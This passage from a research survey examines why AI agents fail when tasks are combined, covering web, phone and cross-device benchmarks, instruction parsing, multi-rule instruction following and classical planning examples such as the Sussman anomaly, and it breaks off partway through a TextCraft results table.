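HTML-T5++ completed 74 percent of the easy task pairs, although its success rates on the individual tasks would predict at least about 99 percent. Multiplying those rates therefore explains almost none of the loss, and combining the tasks must have made at least one of them harder.

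Joining tasks changes several things at once, though. The page contains more elements, the instruction is longer, and the average episode takes 7.2 steps instead of 3.6. Some of an agent's usual actions also become mistakes. In MiniWoB, an agent usually presses Submit right after selecting an option, but in the "Juan" example it has to fill in the text field first.

The medium tasks are those that earlier agents completed 60 to 80 percent of the time. HTML-T5++ completed nearly all of them when they were given separately, but adding one to an easy task lowered its success rate far more than adding another easy task did. Tasks with base scores near 100 percent can evidently differ widely in how well an agent handles them in combination.

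The number of parts in a task did not reliably predict how difficult it was for GPT-4. RCI completed one seven-part task 72 percent of the time and an eight-part task 62 percent of the time, but a four-part task only 54 percent of the time. Page changes caused it much more trouble, probably because RCI writes its plan at the start, when it can see only the first page, while the fine-tuned agents choose each action from the current page.

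Furuta and colleagues also looked for properties that predict which combinations are hard. Across the 50 tasks, average success correlated at 0.69 with the product of the base success rates, −0.58 with the length of the instruction, and −0.43 with the depth of the page (how many layers of elements are nested inside one another). The product therefore accounts for about 48% of the variation between tasks (0.69²). These measures overlap, since adding a part usually lowers the product and lengthens the instruction, so the correlations can't show how much each one contributes.

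### Did the prompts cause the drop?

The prompted agents may instead have failed because their designers had tuned the prompts to single tasks. If so, the drop from 94.0 to 24.9 percent is due more to those prompts than to the difficulty of combining tasks.

Synapse provides the clearest support. In one CompWoB task, the agent must click a button and then a link. Using GPT-4, Synapse succeeded every time when given worked examples of clicking a button, and never when given examples of clicking a link. The model could therefore handle the combination, but its success depended on which examples it was given.

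RCI's settings also seem to have lowered its scores. In the combined tests, Furuta and colleagues used the number of rounds of self-criticism that RCI's designers recommend. With those settings, GPT-3.5 succeeded only 56 percent of the time on a base task that involves selecting an option, compared with 77 to 87 percent without the explicit criticism. At least 15 of the 50 combined tasks include this base task, so RCI's published average of 90.6 percent is too high a baseline for them.

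Examples of the combined task recovered part of the loss. On the 20 pairs of easy tasks, RCI with GPT-4 succeeded 71.5 percent of the time with examples of the two base tasks, and 82.9 percent with two examples of the combined task. Squaring its average base rate of 94 percent gives a rough product baseline of 88 percent. By that estimate, the new examples closed about two-thirds of the gap. These pairs use easier tasks than average, so the true baseline is probably higher and more of the gap may remain.

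The prompts are a good explanation for many of the GPT-3.5 agents' failures, but not for HTML-T5++'s loss of 26 points on easy pairs, because the fine-tuned agents use no worked examples. They had trained only on single-task pages, and demonstrations of combined tasks might have helped them too. But MiniWoB's tasks would form about 187,000 pairs and triples, and Furuta and colleagues argue that nobody can prepare examples for every request a user might make. An agent that needs an example of each combination has not learned to combine tasks in general.

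### Saying "B after A"

The reversed instructions change only the wording and keep the same page, goals and order of actions. For example, "Select rJ and click Submit, after clicking on the 'yes' button" still requires the agent to click "yes" first. With this change, the fine-tuned agents' average fell from 54.8 to 31.0 percent. The prompted agents with GPT-3.5 started lower and fell less, from 24.9 to 18.0 percent.

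Since nothing else differs, the extra failures must come from how the agents handle the wording. Many agents probably carry out steps in the order the sentence mentions them. Tasks with a change of page support this explanation, because an agent that can see only a login form has to log in first, whatever order it took from the sentence. Reversing the wording cut HTML-T5++'s success from 74 to 36 percent on pairs of easy tasks, which share a page, but only from 70 to 65 percent on tasks with a change of page.

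Examples of combined tasks helped here as well. They raised the share of reversed easy pairs that RCI with GPT-4 completed from 57 to 72 percent, which was still 11 points below its score on the ordinary wording.

### The same phone tasks, whole and split by hand

CompWoB compares combined tasks with base tasks on different pages. In *Atomic-to-Compositional Generalization for Mobile Agents with A New Benchmark and Scheduling System*, Guo, Miao and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison on Android phones. They gave agents the same work twice, once as a single instruction and once as separate instructions written by a person.

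The UI-NEXUS benchmark has 100 task templates covering 50 apps, and a person needs about 14 steps for a typical task. It sorts combinations by how the parts depend on each other. In a simple concatenation, the parts are independent, as when the agent saves an address in a map app and changes the phone's sound settings. In a context transition, one part needs the result of another. A "deep dive" also requires the agent to work something out between actions, such as total expenses.

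The comparison covers only the first two types. The percentages match sets of 20 and 15 tasks, so the scores appear to count whole tasks in both conditions:

| Agent | Independent parts, whole | Independent parts, split | Dependent parts, whole | Dependent parts, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3A | 55% | 70% | 60% | 93% |
| Mobile-Agent-v2 | 40% | 45% | 27% | 47% |
| Mobile-Agent-E | 35% | 45% | 27% | 47% |
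| UI-TARS-7B | 10% | 45% | 13% | 80% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 5% | 0% | 0% | 13% |

M3A, a prompted agent that uses GPT-4o, completed 57 percent of all these tasks when they were whole and 80 percent when they were split. UI-TARS-7B, a smaller model trained to operate screens, completed 11 percent when they were whole and 60 percent when they were split. If a task counted as complete only when every part was done in both conditions, then multiplying the success rates of the parts lowers both scores and can't explain the difference.

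When a person splits a task into separate instructions, the agent no longer has to identify the parts, put them in order, track which ones it has finished or carry information between them. It still has to find the right buttons and use each app correctly. Splitting lowers M3A's failure rate by 23 percentage points and leaves 20 points of failure. For UI-TARS-7B, the figures are 49 and 40. Both kinds of difficulty are therefore substantial, though their exact sizes are uncertain because the comparison covers only 35 tasks.

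The gap was larger when the parts of a task depended on each other. M3A gained 15 points from splitting the task when the parts were independent and 33 points when they were dependent. UI-TARS-7B gained 35 and 67 points, respectively. Dependent tasks may have benefited more because the person who split the task also supplied the information that one part needed from another.

Guo and colleagues describe failures that fit this pattern. UI-TARS-7B, which receives only the last five screenshots, would alternate between two apps every few steps without finishing the work in either. Agents also skipped whole parts of an instruction, or made up information they had failed to carry over from an earlier app. OS-Atlas-7B had the more basic problem of not detecting when it had finished. When told to turn on Wi-Fi, it did so and then pressed the switch again. Splitting the instruction can't fix that,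 which helps explain why OS-Atlas-7B scored so low in both conditions.

### Joining tasks by their inputs and outputs

Furuta and colleagues built their combinations by hand because MiniWoB's pages don't share code that would let a program join them. *JARVISGUI* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) automated this work for tasks on Android, Windows and Ubuntu Linux.

Each of JarvisGUI's 118 base tasks has typed inputs and outputs. One task takes a PDF file and produces a copy on the desktop. Its instruction has a blank for the file's location, and checkers can have such blanks too. The types form a hierarchy in which a spreadsheet counts as a file, so a task that accepts any file can use a spreadsheet produced by another task, but a task that requires a spreadsheet can't use the output of one that produces an unspecified file.

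To build a combined task, the program starts with a random base task and picks one of its unused inputs or outputs. It then finds another task with a matching type, connects the two, and repeats until the combined task is long enough. If the two tasks run on different devices, the program inserts a file transfer between them. It also passes along the actual file locations so that each checker looks for the right files. Finally, a language model rewrites the separate instructions as one.

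Matching types don't guarantee a sensible task. One candidate task was to delete a screenshot and then copy it. In another kind of bad combination, a later part moves the file that an earlier part produced, so a checker that runs at the end can't verify whether the earlier part succeeded. Chen and colleagues therefore had a language model rate 2,000 candidates for realism, coherence and whether a program could check them, and kept only tasks with the top score on all three. They inspected 50 of the combined tasks themselves and found ambiguous descriptions in four.

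The finished benchmark has three sets of 50 combined tasks: those with dependent parts on one device, those with independent parts on several devices, and those with dependent parts on several devices. In one demanding task of the last kind, the agent must create a text file on a computer, compare it with another file, send the differences to a phone, add a line there, send the file back and count its lines.

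Six open models completed 29 to 42 percent of the base tasks and 1 to 8 percent of the combined tasks. All six used the same planner, Qwen3-VL-Plus, which looks at the screens and chooses the device and the action. The model under test only finds the point on the screen to click, so the results give little evidence of how well different models plan.

The best of the six, HOLO2, had these results. The subtask scores that Chen and colleagues report imply the average number of parts in each set:

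| Set | Parts per task | Whole tasks completed | Parts completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base tasks | 1 | 42% | 42% |
| One device, dependent parts | 2.5 | 16% | 28% |
| Several devices, independent parts | 2 | 6% | 26% |
| Several devices, dependent parts | 4.3 | 2% | 11% |

Success appears to fall from 16 to 2 percent when dependent tasks span several devices instead of one, and from 6 to 2 percent when tasks across devices have dependent parts instead of independent ones. But the tasks with both features are also much longer, at 4.3 parts against 2.5 and 2 for the other two sets. About 1.3 of those 4.3 parts are file transfers, each of which requires uploading a file to a server through a browser and downloading it on the other device. There is no set of tasks with independent parts on one device, which would show the effect of dependence by itself. Chen and colleagues write that dependent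 tasks on one device were harder than independent ones, but all six models did better on those dependent tasks than on the independent tasks across devices.

Length alone could explain the lowest score. If HOLO2 completed each part 42.4 percent of the time, the product baseline for 4.3 parts would be about 2 percent, the same as its result. For two parts, the baseline would be 18 percent, above the 6 percent it achieved on independent tasks. However, HOLO2 completed 61 percent of base tasks on Ubuntu, 42 percent on Android and only 16 percent on Windows. The baseline for a pair is 25 percent with Ubuntu and Android, 10 percent with Ubuntu and Windows, and 7 percent with Android and Windows. The 6 percent result might therefore be close to the baseline if most pairs included Windows.

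The rate for individual parts is more informative in the independent set, because failing one part doesn't prevent the agent from completing the other. HOLO2 completed 26 percent of these parts. Based on its success rates on the base tasks, we would expect at least 29 percent, the figure if every pair had joined Android with Windows. The parts probably became somewhat harder when combined, perhaps because the agent had to work out which device each one meant. In Chen and colleagues' examples, agents failed to infer that "C drive" meant the Windows computer. But the filter may also have selected harder base tasks, and six percent of 50 tasks is only three successes.

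The step limit may also have lowered the scores on longer tasks. JarvisGUI stops an episode after 50 steps, however many parts the task has. In one successful run that Chen and colleagues describe, the agent was still working at step 35 on a task with only two parts, brightening a picture and setting it as the wallpaper. At that pace, it would run out of steps on a task with four parts.

### Where the gap has closed

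On phones, a program that splits the instruction can recover most of what splitting by hand gains. Guo and colleagues built a scheduler, AGENT-NEXUS, that uses GPT-4o to write one self-contained subtask at a time. After each subtask, it stores the result and revises the remaining plan before handing over the next. With this scheduler, the M3A agent completed 77 percent of the tasks in the comparison, against 57 percent without it and 80 percent when a person did the splitting. M3A itself runs on GPT-4o, so the gain did not come from a stronger model. The average price per step rose from 3.7 to 4 cents, and the average time per step rose from 15 to 19 seconds.

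UI-TARS-7B also improved with the scheduler, from 11 percent to 49 percent by the paper's overall figure, or to 60 percent by its separate results for the two types of task. In this case GPT-4o also did planning and reasoning that the smaller model would otherwise have done, so the improvement did not come only from splitting the task.

The scheduler helped less with online apps, where advertisements and more elaborate screens make each part of a task harder. With the scheduler, UI-TARS-7B completed 28 percent of tasks in English online apps and 32 percent in Chinese ones, up from 8 percent in both. In most of its failed runs, it ran out of steps.

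By 2026, agents that call web services directly instead of operating a screen no longer fell short of the product baseline. The models in APIFlow-Bench beat it even on chains of 20 subtasks, although they still failed about a quarter of those chains.

The published results for screen-based agents mostly involve older or smaller models, so they are weak evidence about what the best current agents can do. CompWoB tested GPT-4 and UI-NEXUS tested GPT-4o, and both models now have much stronger successors. In JarvisGUI, replacing the planner with a newer open model, Kimi K2.6, raised HOLO2's success from 42 to 48 percent on base tasks and from 8 to 11 percent on combined tasks. The gain on combined tasks came entirely from the two easier sets. When the agent had to pass results between devices, it still completed only one task in 50.

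## Turning one sentence into a list of goals

Agents tested on CompWoB failed more often when instructions were worded as "B after A" instead of "A and then B", although the tasks and their order stayed the same. The extra failures came from reading the instruction, the stage where an agent works out the separate goals, their order, and any conditions or prohibitions.

To follow a Crafter instruction such as "Collect two stones and a sapling before you drink, without fighting zombies," an agent has to identify three goals (collecting stones, collecting a sapling and drinking), even though "collect" appears only once. It also has to match each modifier to the right goal, so that "two" applies to the stones and not to the sapling. "Before" means that the agent must collect both items before drinking, but it can collect them in either order. The agent can't rely on word order to work this out,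 since "Before you drink, collect two stones and a sapling" mentions drinking first but still puts it last.

The agent also has to remember the ban on fighting while it works through the goals. It is unclear from the wording whether the ban covers only the collecting, the drink as well, or the rest of the episode. The agent also has to remember a condition such as "if it gets dark", which it may have to check hundreds of steps after reading it.

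Most misreadings still give the agent a task it can carry out. If it mistakenly collects one stone and two saplings, the game continues as normal and nothing on the screen shows the error.

### One instruction with two readings

BabyAI, the grid world of short commands, has 19 levels and shows the agent only a 7-by-7 area in front of it. An example command in *Dual-Process Atomic Skill Learning* (2026), slightly shortened, is "go to a box and go to the purple door, then the grey door". A reader can group this in two ways. Either the grey door comes after both the box and the purple door, or it comes after only the purple door and the agent can visit the box at any time. Writing *b*, *p* and *g* for reaching the box, the purple door and the grey door, the two readings are:

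$$\mathsf{F}(b\wedge\mathsf{F}g)\wedge\mathsf{F}(p\wedge\mathsf{F}g)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathsf{F}b\wedge\mathsf{F}(p\wedge\mathsf{F}g)$$

If the agent visits each place once, there are six possible orders, and checkers for the two readings disagree about one of them:

| Order of visits | Grey door after both | Grey door after purple door only |
|---|---|---|
| Box, purple, grey | success | success |
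| Purple, box, grey | success | success |
| Purple, grey, box | failure | success |
| Any order with grey before purple | failure | failure |

In BabyAI's grammar, "and" always groups more tightly than "then", so the stricter reading is correct. Ordinary English has no such rule, but an agent that is unsure can still succeed by visiting the grey door last, which satisfies both readings. Similarly, never fighting a zombie satisfies every reading of the Crafter ban. Following the strictest reading fails only when it forbids something that one of the goals requires.

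### SCAN and gSCAN

Neural networks used to be bad at combining words from their training data in new ways. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2018) introduced SCAN, a set of about 20,000 commands such as "jump twice" that a network translates into a sequence of actions. Networks translated over 99 percent of new commands correctly when the test commands were randomly chosen. But when the training commands included "jump" only by itself and other verbs in many combinations, the best network got about 1 percent of the new "jump" combinations right. It had learned "walk twice" and "run twice" without learning that "twice" applies to any verb. On commands that needed longer action sequences than those in training, the best result was about 21 percent.

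Ruis, Andreas and colleagues moved such commands into a grid world with gSCAN (2020). Their baseline network succeeded on 98 percent of ordinary test commands, but on only 24 percent of commands whose target was a red square, which had never been a target in training. It never succeeded when the target lay in a direction it hadn't travelled in training. Since the words in those commands were familiar, that last failure has little to do with reading.

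Most of this is now solved. In 2022, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues had a language model split each SCAN command into smaller parts and translate them one after another. Given 14 worked examples, the model translated at least 99 percent of the commands correctly, including on the test with longer commands. In 2021, Qiu, Hu and colleagues found that a fairly standard network with attention between words and objects did well on most of gSCAN's tests.

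### Does reading explain what is left of BabyAI?

BALROG, a suite of games for testing language-model agents, includes five types of BabyAI task, with the surroundings described in text. GPT-4o averaged 78 percent across them. The simple agent in *Better, Faster, Stronger*, which runs on GPT-5.4-mini, has trouble only with the sequenced type, where it succeeds about 67 percent of the time.

Some instructions give the goals in reverse order, as in "go to the red box after you pick up the blue ball", but the paper's other results suggest that misreading causes only a minority of the failures. In the paper's main method, a coding agent studies past episodes and writes functions that the playing agent can call. One version of the coding agent couldn't run code to analyse those episodes. It wrote a function for approaching objects that were hidden, blocked or off to one side, but left GPT-5.4-mini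 to interpret the instructions. With this version's functions, the playing agent put the goals in the wrong order in 6.7 percent of episodes.

If the simple agent misorders goals equally often, misreading the instruction accounts for about 7 of its 33 percentage points of failure, or a fifth. The rest would come from finding and reaching the objects. This estimate is rough because 6.7 percent of 30 test episodes is only two episodes. The simple agent was also limited to 30 model calls per episode and used one for each move, while a learned function can make many moves in one call. However, the paper reports that a larger limit made little difference to success.

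The full method also removed the ordering errors, and success became nearly perfect. The coding agent tested several parsers on past instructions, noticed the reversed wordings, and wrote a list of patterns that checks for "go to X after you pick up Y" before reading from left to right. A list of patterns can cover BabyAI's small grammar, but not the requests people usually make.

For a weaker model, GPT-OSS-20B, the hardest of the five task types was a single command: putting one object next to another. In *Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents* (Fernandes, Fehring and colleagues, 2026), one agent using this model succeeded at it 8.3 percent of the time. Automatically rewriting the agent's prompts raised this to as much as 72.5 percent without any change to the model. Trained policies also do poorly on this command. The best method in *DAIL* (2025) opened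 the right door in 99 percent of unfamiliar tasks but put an object in the right place in only 49 percent.

"Put the yellow key next to a green ball" contains only one verb, but the agent has to find two objects, pick up one, carry it and put it down beside the other. Some failures might still come from misreading the command, such as looking for a green key. Fernandes and colleagues found that BALROG's standard agent improved from 29 to 59 percent across the five types when its prompt explained what counts as finishing a task and gave advice on navigation. Some apparent planning failures may therefore come from uncertainty about what the agent has to do.

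In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) let language-model agents ask a separate program where an unseen object was likely to be, given where they had already searched. The agents succeeded more often in partially observable text games, even though the models and instructions were unchanged. This also suggests that the difficulty lies in something other than reading the instructions.

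### Many requirements in one prompt

A text-only test has no environment for the model to act in. The model gets a writing task with a list of requirements, and usually a program checks the result. *When Instructions Multiply* adds between one and ten compatible rules to each of 216 writing tasks, so that only the number of rules changes. *SWE-IF* (2025) adds requirements to coding tasks. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) uses 10 to 160 rules and varies their format and place in the prompt. *AGENTIF* (2025) takes its instructions from real agent applications. These instructions average 1,723 words and about 12 requirements, some of which apply only under certain conditions.

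Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, went much further with IFScale, which asks for a business report containing up to 500 particular words. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) repeats the test with newer models and a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The results for AgentIF and *Prompt Design at Scale* in this table come from a review of the field by Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*:

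| Test | Each requirement | What the score counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Instructions Multiply* | a rule on format or wording | responses that meet every rule | 57% with 5 rules, 21% with 10 |
| Vasileva | one of 36 kinds, from banned words to exact counts | responses that meet every rule | below 50% at 7 rules for GPT-5.5, and at 3 or fewer for 12 of 15 models |
| *SWE-IF* | a rule for code | responses that meet every rule | below 50% at 3 or more rules for most leading models |
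| *AGENTIF* | a rule from a real agent prompt | responses that meet every rule | below 30% for the best model |
| *Prompt Design at Scale* | a rule that a program can check | responses that meet every rule | almost 0% by 80 rules |
| Jaroslawicz and colleagues | include a given word | words included | 68% of 500 for the best model |
| Arize | include a given word | words included | 100% of 500, and 99% of 5,000 for GPT-5.5 |

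The last two rows look better partly because their scores are based on individual words. A report that includes 99 percent of 5,000 required words still lacks 50. Scores also depend on how responses are checked. In *When Instructions Multiply*, GPT-4o judged that 66 percent of responses met all ten rules, but only 21 percent did.

In the table, GPT-5.5 included all 500 required words, yet met seven mixed requirements less than half the time. A model that can keep track of 500 requirements from one prompt can also remember seven, so the difficulty must lie in the content of those seven.

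### Which requirements models drop

In IFScale, models mostly left out required words instead of using the wrong form of them. When given 500 words to include, Llama 4 Scout omitted about 35 for every one that it altered. Errors were most concentrated among words late in the list when it had 150 to 200 words, and were spread more evenly when it had more than 300.

As Vasileva added requirements of different kinds, success fell twice as fast for rules about structure, such as the number of sentences, as for rules about particular words. With eight or more requirements, models' success rate at avoiding a banned word was still 89 percent of its original level. When Vasileva combined a ban on digits with a requirement that needed them, models obeyed the ban 91 percent of the time and never met the requirement. Prohibitions are easier to follow in text than in a game, because a writer can avoid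 most words without effort, while an agent may have to walk around the thing it must avoid.

Many failures were near misses. On a rule against repeating words, responses earned 79 percent of the available partial credit but fully complied only 28 percent of the time. A model that nearly complies has probably understood the rule but failed to follow it throughout the response.

### What text-only tests isolate

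These tests have no map to search and no creatures to fight, so a model can't fail at navigation or motor control, but it can still fail at writing. When Vasileva had three models plan before writing, they didn't meet more requirements than they did without planning. But with a larger output limit, DeepSeek V4 Pro fell below 50 percent at five requirements instead of three. In IFScale, OpenAI's o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) when it had to include 500 words, so roughly every third word had to be a required one. Arize found that when Gemini 3.1 Pro had to include more than 5,000 words, it often used up its output limit on reasoning and wrote little or no report.

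Kutomanov designed a test in which the writing is almost trivial. The model copies a meaningless text while following a list of rules, such as replacing one word with another wherever it occurs. GPT-4o mini, an older small model, could handle about 37 rules with 95 percent of its replacements correct. When every word needed replacing, it could handle only about 18. The rules were just as easy to read in both cases, so even in this simple task, having to make more replacements halved the number of rules the model appeared able to handle.

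Keeping track of instructions is a separate problem in long conversations. Kutomanov's review describes a test called MMMT-IF, in which users add requirements over as many as 20 turns. Repeating all the requirements at the end raised the share that models met by 22 percentage points, so the models had been losing track of requirements they were able to meet. But in *Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?* (2025), models could reproduce earlier instructions accurately and still failed to resolve conflicts between them.

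### Translating instructions into formulas or code

Asking a model to translate an instruction into temporal logic or code measures more directly how well it understands the instruction, because the output is short and the model doesn't have to carry out the task. The Embodied Agent Interface, a benchmark for household agents, also scores this step separately.

Scoring should compare the meaning of formulas rather than their text. F *b* ∧ F(*p* ∧ F *g*) and F(*p* ∧ F *g*) ∧ F *b* accept exactly the same episodes even though they are written differently. The formulas for the two readings of the BabyAI command look alike, but only one accepts an episode in which the agent visits the box last. A program can check whether two formulas are equivalent and, if they aren't, produce an episode that satisfies only one of them.

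In *NL2TL* (2023), Chen, Gandhi and colleagues trained a fairly small language model on sentences with placeholders instead of object names, which separates understanding a sentence from identifying the objects it refers to. After some further training on a given type of task, the model translated more than 95 percent of instructions correctly. Models have improved a lot since then, but accuracy on complex instructions can be much lower than an average like this. If a model gets each relation in a sentence right 98 percent of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole formula right 90 percent of the time with five relations and 82 percent with ten.

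Translation tests also depend on the reference formula, which records one reading of each sentence. A model that chooses the other reasonable reading of an ambiguous instruction gets no credit, although a person might have made the same choice. Improving the model can't fix this, so the agent would have to ask what the user meant or act in a way that satisfies both readings.

### Which agents still misread

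Understanding instructions is a bottleneck for trained policies that learned language from a limited set of examples. CrafText's agents did worse when a familiar goal was paraphrased, and CompWoB's fine-tuned agents often failed when the instruction listed the tasks in the reverse of the order required. A language model that turns the instruction into a plan for the policy can help, but only if it produces the same plan for different wordings of a request.

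Strong language-model agents rarely misread short, unambiguous instructions. SCAN is no longer hard for them, and even GPT-5.4-mini, a small model run with little reasoning, seems to misorder only a few percent of BabyAI's sequenced instructions. When such an agent fails at two or three clearly stated goals, the failure is more likely to come from a stage after reading the instruction.

The evidence is weaker for long prompts full of conditions and exceptions. AgentIF's low scores come from models of early 2025 and measure reading, retention and writing together. On AdvancedIF, a set of expert-written conversations with up to 20 criteria each, GPT-5 met every criterion 78 percent of the time, according to Kutomanov, although the judge was another model and may have been too generous. Current models can keep track of hundreds of simple demands, but it remains unclear whether they can reliably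 work out which of many conditional rules applies at a given moment, as an agent must do at every step.

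## Ordering the goals and finding unstated steps

After an agent correctly identifies the goals in its instruction, it still needs one sequence of actions that achieves them all. Planning each goal separately and joining the plans end to end often wastes effort and sometimes fails.

Combining goals can also save work. *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* (Gupta and Nau, 1992) gives the example of John, who lives two miles from a bakery and two miles from a dairy, with one mile between the shops. He travels eight miles if he buys bread and milk on separate trips, but five if he visits both shops on one trip. *Enabling-Condition Interactions and Finding Good Plans* (Nau, 1993) calls this an enabling-condition interaction, because a side effect of achieving one goal makes another easier. In a deleted-condition interaction, the side effect instead removes something the agent will need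 later.

Crafter has examples of most of these relations. Drinking water and collecting a sapling are nearly independent, since they affect each other only through the walking involved. An agent has to make a stone pickaxe before it can make an iron one. When two goals use up the same material, completing one can leave too little for the other.

### The Sussman anomaly, move by move

The classic example of goals that undo each other comes from the blocks world, a table with a few cubes on it. A move takes one block with nothing on top and puts it on the table or on another such block. In the Sussman anomaly, block C sits on block A, while A and B stand on the table. The goals are to have A on B and B on C.

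| Move | Achieve "A on B" first | Achieve "B on C" first | Plan for both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C to the table | B onto C | C to the table |
| 2 | A onto B | B back to the table | B onto C |
| 3 | A back to the table | C to the table | A onto B |
| 4 | B onto C | B onto C | |
| 5 | A onto B | A onto B | |

An agent that starts with "A on B" has to take A off again before it can move B. An agent that starts with "B on C" puts B on C while C is still on A, which leaves A under two blocks. Either way, the agent has to undo a finished goal and needs at least five moves. The three-move plan first moves C off A, which is a step towards "A on B", then puts B on C, and finally puts A on B.

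The instruction omits where C belongs, but C has to be at the bottom of the tower, so it must stand on the table. Gupta and Nau show how to work out such missing conditions for any blocks-world problem. Once the agent adds "C on the table" as a third goal, it can achieve the three goals in order from the bottom up without undoing anything.

### Two tools and one piece of iron

In Crafter, an iron pickaxe and an iron sword each take one piece of wood, one of coal and one of iron, and the agent must make them beside a table and a furnace. To mine the iron, the agent first needs a table, a wooden pickaxe and a stone pickaxe, which together take another four pieces of wood.

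| Needed | Pickaxe alone | Sword alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Coal | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Iron | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Tables | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stone pickaxes | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An agent can collect too much material or too little. If it carries out two complete plans in a row, it collects ten pieces of wood and builds a second table it doesn't need. If it merges the plans by listing each requirement once, it collects five pieces of wood and one of iron, enough for only one tool. To get the right totals, it has to know that tables and tools last but materials get used up. The closures described earlier list the achievements an instruction requires, but not these quantities.

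Ordering the goals well can save an agent a trip, though it doesn't reduce the materials needed. Suppose the instruction is "Make an iron sword and collect a diamond", and the agent is at its crafting table and furnace with materials for only one tool. Collecting the diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which the instruction doesn't mention. If the agent makes the pickaxe first, it can look for the diamond and more iron on the same trip, then return to make the sword. If it makes the sword first, it has to fetch more iron, return to make the pickaxe, and go out again for the diamond.

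### How much a split saves

Planning programs search through possible sequences of actions. With 10 actions to choose from at each step and a plan of 10 steps, there are 10<sup>10</sup>, or 10 billion, sequences. Now suppose the problem splits into two independent goals, each with its own five actions and a plan of five steps. Searching them separately takes at most 2 × 5<sup>5</sup> = 6,250 sequences. In general, for *b* actions, *d* steps and *k* equal, independent goals, the number falls from

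$$b^{d}\qquad\text{to}\qquad k\left(\frac{b}{k}\right)^{d/k}$$

If all 10 actions stay relevant to both halves, the count is 2 × 10<sup>5</sup>, or 200,000, which is still a huge saving.

Goals that aren't independent may still be serialisable, meaning the agent can achieve them one at a time in some order without undoing the earlier ones. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) credits Richard Korf with analysing how such properties affect the cost of search. Choosing the right order isn't always enough. In the Sussman anomaly, achieving "B on C" first works only if the agent has already moved C to the table.

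Lipovetzky and Geffner, in *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, measured how much of the difficulty comes from having several goals. They split each standard test problem for planning programs with *N* goals into *N* problems with one goal each, for a total of 37,921. Their search program explores forward from the starting state without using the goal to guide it. At first it keeps a new state only if some fact has become true for the first time. If that fails, it also keeps states in which a pair of facts is true together for the first time, and so on.

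This program solved 91 percent of the single-goal problems, while an ordinary breadth-first search solved 23 percent. For the original problems, Lipovetzky and Geffner ran it repeatedly, keeping the goals achieved so far and searching until it achieved one more. The results differed sharply between types of problem, even where every single goal was easy:

| Type of problem | Single goals solved using at most pairs of facts | Original problems solved |
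|---|---|---|
| Blocks World | 100% | 50 of 50 |
| Logistics | 100% | 28 of 28 |
| Elevators | 100% | 27 of 30 |
| NoMystery | 100% | 0 of 20 |
| Floortile | 100% | 0 of 20 |

In NoMystery, trucks deliver packages with limited fuel, and in Floortile, robots paint a floor but can't drive over painted tiles. The program probably fails because it achieves some goals in a way that leaves too little fuel or no clear path for the rest. Lipovetzky and Geffner acknowledge that their method can lead to such dead ends. Misreading and clumsy execution can't explain these composition gaps, because the programs receive the exact rules and the full state of the world.

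### What the complexity results do and don't show

Bylander proved that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete, even if each action has only two preconditions and two effects. PSPACE-complete problems are among the hardest that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and computer scientists believe they have no fast general solution. With one precondition and one effect per action, the problem is still NP-hard, and *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) describes its exact complexity as an open question.

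Limiting the number of goals rarely makes the general planning problem easier, because "any single goal can expand into many subgoals", as Bylander puts it. Whether actions can make true facts false matters more. If actions can only make facts true, and never require a fact to be false, an agent can take every available action until all its goals are met. Crafter's achievement tree would be this easy if materials never ran out.

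Finding the shortest plan is also much harder than finding any plan. In the blocks world, an agent can put every block on the table and then build the towers from the bottom up, moving each block at most twice. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, but Gupta and Nau show that the difficulty doesn't come from goals that undo each other. Their simple procedure, which moves a block whenever it can go straight to its final place, solves the Sussman anomaly in three moves.

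Short plans are hard to find because of what Gupta and Nau call deadlocks. Suppose block A is on C and block B is on D, and the goals are to have A on D and B on C. Each block is in the other's way, so one has to wait on the table. When many deadlocks overlap, it becomes hard to choose which blocks to set aside. In one of Gupta and Nau's examples, moving a certain block to the table resolves three of six deadlocks at once, more than moving any other block would. But every plan that makes this move takes at least 16 moves, and the shortest plan takes 15.

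These proofs concern the hardest cases as problems grow, so they are weak evidence about how hard an instruction with two or three goals is. Bylander cites evidence that many NP-complete problems are hard only within narrow ranges, and his own result that most planning problems are easy under certain assumptions about their distribution. Most benchmarks also accept any plan that works, and in the blocks world it is easy to find one at most twice as long as the shortest. The difficulty of finding the shortest plan therefore matters only when the step limit is tight.

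A short instruction can require a very long plan. The blocks world includes the Towers of Hanoi puzzle if the table has limited room and large blocks can't go on small ones. Moving a tower of 10 discs from one place to another takes at least 1,023 moves.

No plan can satisfy some requests, such as putting A on B and B on A. Gupta and Nau's procedure detects this before it makes a move. Plancraft, a benchmark of Minecraft crafting tasks, includes some impossible tasks on purpose, so the agent also has to recognise when to give up.

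### TextCraft by recipe depth

TextCraft is a text game in which an agent gathers and crafts items using Minecraft-style recipes. The agent has no map to search and no monsters to avoid, so the game tests fairly directly whether it can find unstated steps. Tasks are sorted by depth, the number of layers of recipes beneath the target item.

*Complete Cyclic Subtask Graphs for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Gharzeddine and Saab, 2026) tests GPT-4o-mini at three depths. It compares ReAct, a simple agent in which one model alternates between reasoning and acting, with agents that divide the task into subtasks. In the "forward only" version, the agent can retry its current subtask or move on to one that depends on it. In the two "free choice" versions, a separate model call reviews progress after each stretch of work and can choose any subtask next, including an earlier one. One uses subtasks written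 for the specific task, and the other uses a general set written once for the whole benchmark. The table also includes ALFWorld, a text game about household chores in which the agent must search for objects.

| Tasks | ReAct | Forward only | Free choice, task-specific | Free choice, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, depth 2 | 94.3% | 88.0% | 85.2% | 93.9% |
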